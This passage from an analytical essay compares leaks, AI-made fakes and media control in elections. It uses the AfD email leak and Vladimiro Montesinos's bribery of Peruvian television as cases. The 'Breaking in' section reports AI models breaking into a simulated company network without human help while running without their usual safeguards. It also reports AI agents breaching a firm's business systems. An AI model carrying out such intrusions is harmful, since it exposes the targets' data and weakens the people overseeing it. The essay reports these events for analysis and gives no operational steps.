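AI also makes the leaker's own work easier, starting with reading the stolen material. The hackers who targeted the AfD took 48,724 other documents besides the roughly 420,000 emails, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Was im AfD-Leak steckt*. Reading the emails alone, at one minute each, would take one person about 7,000 hours, or three and a half years of full-time work. German newsrooms divided up parts of the archive and published findings within days, but Rath (2026), in *Rechtliche Bedeutung der AfD-Leaks*, expected the search for evidence that could support a ban on the party to be long and laborious.

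A language model can read all of it in hours. If the average email has 300 words and the model costs a dollar per million words, one pass costs about $126. The hackers' website has software-made summaries and severity ratings, which suggests that leakers already work this way. The low cost also makes old archives more valuable, since someone who stole a party's mailbox years ago and gave up on it can now find out what it contains.

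But a model can't find a secret that isn't in the archive, and its summaries can mislead. Keith's and Cremer's real emails were about expelling a colleague, and a model that noticed only the subject could easily have listed them as evidence of extremism. Someone still has to read the few thousand messages the model picks out.

The target of a leak and the press can use the same tools. Orlow's staff could search years of her mail in an afternoon and publish the thirty-nine emails in which she turned developers away. In Gratton and colleagues' model, faster checking favours people who have a real scandal to release. AI should therefore help honest leakers more than dishonest ones, as long as reporters can get the whole archive.

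### Breaking in

AI may also increase the supply of stolen documents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that these two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The newer model's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network, the models ran without their usual safeguards, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

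Real companies are vulnerable too. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages, the kind of material leakers want. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, and said that Cathedral had overstated the risk. The hackers who breached the AfD also got in through an outside supplier, and few parties or campaigns can spend as much on security as a leading AI company.

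Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses first, so nobody knows yet how far the number of thefts will rise. The number of scandals won't rise as much. Russian officers needed only fake login pages to get John Podesta's emails in 2016, and Iran's hackers stole genuine Trump campaign files in 2024, but no big newsroom would print them. Some of the most damaging material, such as the Ibiza video, involved no hacking. If every campaign's mailbox leaks, editors will have to ignore most of the leaks, and voters may stop being shocked.

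Leaks can also expose forgers. Files from John Mark Dougan's devices showed who had paid for Storm-1516 more clearly than years of studying its fake videos had. Anyone running thousands of synthetic personas has to keep instructions, invoices and account lists somewhere, and better hacking tools put those records at risk too.

### Leakers, forgers or deniers?

AI probably helps leakers most, because breaking in and reading what they stole used to limit what they could do, and both are getting easier. AI saves forgers money on making fakes, but that was seldom their main problem. The AfD forgeries spread further than many covert AI campaigns and may not have needed AI. Deniers benefit from fakes that other people make, since each one lends their denial some plausibility.

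The leaker's advantage depends on proof, however. Someone who releases a large archive of signed emails early enough for reporters to check has little to fear from a false denial. A waiter who recorded one of a politician's conversations on an old phone is worse off than he would have been ten years ago, because the politician can call the recording a deepfake and the waiter may have no other evidence. In the last two or three days before a vote, even someone with a signed archive may not have time to prove it is real, and a false denial or forged screenshot can affect the result if nobody disproves it before the polls close.

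## Which does more for less, fabricated media or timed leaks?

To compare the strategies fairly, it helps to separate two kinds of information control. The firm with four thousand fake accounts has to fight for attention, while a platform owner, or a government that controls the broadcasters, already has it. Here is how each compares with a leaker who holds a genuine document:

| | Firm with fake accounts | Platform owner or government | Leaker |
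|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Cheap content, expensive attention | Very high to gain control, low afterwards | Low if someone offers the material, otherwise unpredictable |
| Reach | Usually small | Most of the population | Large if big newsrooms publish, otherwise small |
| Persuasion rate | Probably below the 3% to 8% first estimated for Fox News | Perhaps a few per cent | Unknown for votes |
| Decay | Large unless the fakes come out late | Small, because exposure is daily | Small if the release is late |
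| Secrecy | Investigators often find it, sometimes after the vote | Staff know, outsiders can rarely check | The material is public, but the leaker may stay hidden |
| Repeatability | Every election | Every day | Only with new material |
| Needed at the start | Accounts, AI tools and a way to find an audience | A dominant channel | A real secret and someone willing to publish it |

Even when content is cheap to produce, winning votes with it can be expensive. Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of winning a vote with a chatbot. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements and got 55 people to say something to the bot, or $3.68 a conversation including the cost of running the model. In their survey experiment, about one person in twenty still held the new view five weeks after a conversation, so they estimated the cost at $74 a vote. Paying people a dollar to talk lowered the estimate to $53,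 and recruiting them through a survey site lowered it to $48. Their estimate for ordinary video advertising was $100 a vote.

The advertising prices and the number of conversations were measured, but the comparison depends on an assumption about how much of each effect carries over outside the survey. Chen and colleagues assumed that all of the chatbot's effect does, but only 1% of the video's, the lowest figure that any of their twelve experts gave. At 14%, the experts' median, a vote won by the video would cost about $7. If the chatbot's effect also shrank to 14%, a vote won by the chatbot would cost between $340 and $530. They also calculated that showing the paid advertisement to 130 million American adults would win only about 57,000 votes.

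Fakes are easier to repeat than leaks, because someone who holds Orlow's email can surprise voters with it only once. According to Bernhard, John Mark Dougan's work for the Moscow think tank behind Storm-1516 goes back to 2021. Hock reports that the operation tried to stir up voters before the 2026 state elections in Saxony-Anhalt and Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, more than a year after journalists had exposed its interference in Germany's federal election.

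### An invented race

All the numbers in this example are made up. Suppose Orlow's state has ten million voters, and 55% of them are not already on her rival's side. The calculation is the formula for votes gained, with decay added:

votes switched = voters × reach × share not on side × persuasion rate × share of the effect left on polling day

The firm's fakes reach 10% of voters and persuade 5% of the persuadable ones, but half of the effect is gone by polling day. The leaked email reaches 60% of voters and persuades only 1% of the persuadable ones, but it keeps 90% of its effect because it comes out late.

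Fakes: 10,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.55 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 13,750

Leak: 10,000,000 × 0.60 × 0.55 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 29,700

The leak switches more than twice as many votes, although each voter who sees the fakes is five times as likely to change sides. Neither would beat Orlow, because her two-point lead is 200,000 votes and her rival needs 100,000 people to switch.

The order flips once the fakes reach about 22% of voters. A platform owner could manage that easily, but the firm probably couldn't.

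Part of the leak's advantage comes from timing, which the firm could match. If it released its fakes in the last few days and kept 90% of their effect, it would switch 24,750 votes, and it would overtake the leak at a reach of 12%. Assuming that the leak also keeps 90% of its effect is generous to the leaker. If a message's effect halves in ten days, as some research on decay suggests, an email published nine days before the vote keeps about 54% of its effect and switches about 17,700 votes. To keep 90%, the leaker would have to publish about a day and a half before the polls open, when reporters have little time to check the email and many voters may never hear of it. Continued coverage could slow the decay, but nobody has measured by how much.

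Someone choosing a strategy a year ahead also has to allow for finding nothing worth leaking. If the chance of getting a publishable email is below about 46%, the fakes switch more votes on average.

### Which numbers are guesses

Past election results and polls give the number of voters, and the share who aren't already supporters, to within a few points. The evidence on the fakes is weaker but still useful. Most covert campaigns that have been exposed reached far fewer than 10% of voters, and the 5% persuasion rate is in the range first estimated for Fox News, so both assumptions probably overstate the firm's effect. It is reasonable to assume that a message loses half its effect when people see it a few weeks before the vote.

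The leak's reach and persuasion rate are both guesses, and the closest evidence is mixed. Leaflets about corrupt politicians changed almost no votes in field experiments, while published audits in Brazil led to mayors losing their jobs. At a persuasion rate of 0.5%, the leak switches 14,850 votes, hardly more than the fakes do. At 3%, it switches 89,100, which nearly eliminates Orlow's lead. So the ranking depends mostly on the persuasion rate, which is the number researchers know least about.

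### What Vladimiro Montesinos paid

Peru in the 1990s provides a different kind of evidence, a record of what one man paid for political control. Alberto Fujimori became president in 1990, and his intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, ran much of the government in his name. Montesinos bribed opposition politicians, judges and media owners, made them sign receipts and even contracts, and filmed many of the meetings. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records and later testimony to work out what he paid between 1998 and 2000.

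The television channels together got more than $3 million a month. The politicians he needed for a majority in Congress cost less than $300,000, and the judges about $250,000, though that last figure is a guess from incomplete records. The most-watched channel alone got $1.5 million, five times as much as all the opposition politicians combined.

Montesinos paid another station, Channel 2, $500,000 a month to let him review each day's news before it aired and to broadcast nothing about candidates or political issues without his written approval. Its previous majority owner, Baruch Ivcher, said he had turned down a $19 million bribe. After the channel reported on Montesinos's income in 1997, the government stripped Ivcher of his citizenship. Foreigners could not own television channels, so a judge could hand the station to friendlier shareholders. The case led to protests in Lima and a critical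 resolution in the US House of Representatives.

McMillan and Zoido give two reasons why bribing television owners cost so much. First, Montesinos needed every popular channel, because any one of them could report what the others hid, so each owner could hold out for more. In Congress, Fujimori's party held 51 of the 120 seats, so Montesinos needed only ten more votes from 69 opposition members, and if one asked too much, he could try another. Second, television reached the whole public, whose anger was the greatest threat to the regime. The owners were also richer than the judges, though their channels were heavily in debt, which probably made them cheaper to buy.

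These prices show how much Montesinos valued television coverage, but its actual effect may have been different. Fujimori won a third term in May 2000, but many people considered the election rigged, so nobody can say how many votes the friendly coverage brought him.

### The tape

During the 2000 election campaign, Montesinos paid an opposition congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to join Fujimori's party, and filmed the payment. Montesinos's bookkeeper, Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, took the tape from his office, and it reached two opposition congressmen, Fernando Olivera and Luis Iberico. Iberico had been a journalist, and Montesinos had once paid a channel $50,000 to fire him and a colleague.

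Montesinos later complained that a public official had received $100,000 for the tape, according to the Congress of Peru's press note *Es paradójico que Montesinos se manifieste sobre obtención de vídeos* (2004). In the same note, Iberico insists that he did nothing irregular in getting the tape. If the figure is right, the tape cost about as much as Montesinos spent on television in a day.

Olivera showed the tape at a press conference in a Lima hotel on 14 September 2000. Montesinos ordered the television owners to "play this down". But he had never bribed Channel N, a cable station with only tens of thousands of subscribers, and it showed the tape over and over. Activists put up big screens in the streets for people who didn't have cable. Kouri said on television that the money was a loan. Few can have believed him, and more people learned about the tape as a result. Then the bribed channels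 started showing it too.

Two days after the broadcast, Fujimori promised new elections in which he would not stand, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Attacks on the Press 2000* (2001). Feinstein's *The Peruvian Townsend Commission Report and Declassified U.S. Documentation* (2002) reports that Fujimori fled to Japan on 13 November and that Congress removed him on 21 November, 68 days after the tape aired.

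The tape came out when the government was already weak. Economic growth had averaged 1.2% a year since 1998, and the election had brought protesters onto the streets. Independent newspapers had accused the government of corruption before, but Montesinos could deny a written story and accuse the reporters of something worse. A film of him handing over cash was much harder to explain away. A later tape showed him counting out money for a television executive. In American RadioWorks' *The "Vladivideos"*, the journalist Sally Bowen says ordinary Peruvians were struck by the greed it showed in men they already knew were rich.

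A similar leak failed in Ukraine the same year. A bodyguard had secretly recorded President Leonid Kuchma telling officials to harass opponents and manipulate the presidential vote. The recordings also included talk of getting rid of Georgy Gongadze, a journalist whose headless body turned up in a forest. Kuchma outlasted the protests by thousands of people. His government controlled the newspapers and television, so the transcripts spread online. That control may be why he stayed in office, but the two countries differed in many other ways, and the Ukrainian recordings were audio only.

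### Control as protection against leaks

Channel N was nearly useless for propaganda, since buying it would have added only tens of thousands of viewers to the millions Montesinos already reached. But when the tape came out, this one gap in his control was enough to let the story spread.

Suppression needs more complete control than propaganda does. Someone who controls 95% of what people watch gets about 95% of the benefit of slanting it, but may get almost no benefit from hiding a scandal if outlets with the remaining 5% can report it and the others then have to follow.

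But successful suppression may be more effective than propaganda. Suppose the owner of the biggest platform in Orlow's state is on her side, and he and friendly broadcasters cut the reach of the email from 60% to 5%. In the invented race, this saves her about 27,000 votes, twice as many as the firm's fakes won for her rival. Montesinos seems to have valued silence too, since the contract with Channel 2 gave him a veto over political coverage. When the bribed channels ignored an opposition candidate's press conference, Montesinos boasted that "it never existed", although Channel N had shown it.

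He also paid tabloids for attacks. One got $3,000 to $4,000 for each front-page headline, and the tabloids ran hundreds of stories defaming journalists who investigated the government. CPJ describes a smear campaign against the journalist Cecilia Valenzuela in September 2000 that stopped after a week, when international organisations condemned it. So the Peruvian evidence doesn't show that control is useful only for hiding things.

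Montesinos's method would be harder to copy now, because anyone with a phone can do what Channel N did. But the owner of a feed can show each person something different. McMillan and Zoido argue that television is powerful partly because viewers know that everyone else is watching. Someone who is angry about a bribe will join a protest only if they expect others to come. A nurse who comes across Orlow's email in her own feed can't tell whether her neighbours have seen it. The owner could leave the email up for anyone who searches for it and still keep people from knowing who else has seen it. This is speculation, but such control over feeds would make an almost complete hold on the media more useful than it was in Peru.

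### Who has to be convinced

McMillan and Zoido conclude that Montesinos feared the masses more than the elite. He said he didn't care about *El Comercio*, a serious newspaper that printed 80,000 copies, because a television channel reached two million people.

Yet only a few people ended the regime. Television owners stopped cooperating with it, Fujimori called new elections, and Congress removed him. Many of them must have known or guessed what Montesinos did, since some were taking his money. According to Feinstein, the American embassy told Washington the day after the broadcast that the tape was "clearly authentic", partly because it already knew that he filmed most of his meetings. After the broadcast, these owners and politicians also knew that the public had seen what he did. They seem to have acted because they expected the public to react.

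The formula for votes switched can't measure this kind of effect. Heinz-Christian Strache in Austria and Debbie Wasserman Schultz in the United States also lost their positions before any voter had a say. In 2018, Peru's President Pedro Pablo Kuczynski resigned after a congressman released videos of colleagues offering construction projects in return for help against impeachment. If a few dozen people can remove someone, a leak may be enough even if it changes only 1% of votes, or none.

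Fakes are worse suited to this audience. A party chairman who sees the hospital video can phone Orlow, ask for the original and wait a day before deciding anything. An AI assistant that chose what he read each morning might influence him more, but no one is known to have used one this way.

### When each strategy wins

Leaking does more for less than fabricating media when someone already has a genuine, surprising and easily proved document in a country with competing newsrooms. The advantage is greatest when a few people make the decision, or when the target's supporters have an acceptable alternative, as in a primary. But the leaker can't create these conditions. The file on JD Vance was genuine, but no big newsroom would print it, and hundreds of thousands of leaked AfD emails hardly moved the party's polls.

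Leaks also cost more than the famous cases suggest, because some attempts fail. If the leaker in the invented race paid $100,000 for the email, each vote would cost her about $3.40. Suppose the firm shows its fakes ten times to each of the million voters it reaches and pays $50 per thousand views, the price that campaign professionals gave Chen and colleagues. Each vote would then cost the firm about $36. The leaker would lose her advantage if only one in eleven such purchases yielded something a newspaper would print.

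Fakes make more sense when there is nothing to leak, or in a local race where voters know little about the candidates. The firm can also try again at the next election, but it still needs an audience. A platform owner or government already has one and can slant what it shows for years, so its prospects are much better than the firm's and probably better than a leaker's if few rival channels remain. Holding that position in Peru cost more than $3 million a month, even for a man who also controlled the secret police.

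The strategies also work together. Montesinos had a large stock of damaging recordings, which kept his accomplices loyal and made it dangerous for Fujimori to fire him. He also controlled nearly every television channel, which made it harder for anyone else to expose him. Control can also extend a leak's reach. An owner who sides with Orlow's rival can put her genuine email at the top of every feed and let her explanation drop out of view, without publishing anything false. A real leak also makes forgeries more believable, as the fake AfD emails showed.

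But covert control also produces material for leaks. Montesinos filmed his visitors partly because no court would enforce a bribe, and he needed proof of what each of them had done. About 1,600 people later faced criminal charges for their part in his network, and any of them could have talked. Someone who used AI to bias a feed would need far fewer accomplices, so fewer people could leak evidence as Matilde Pinchi Pinchi did.
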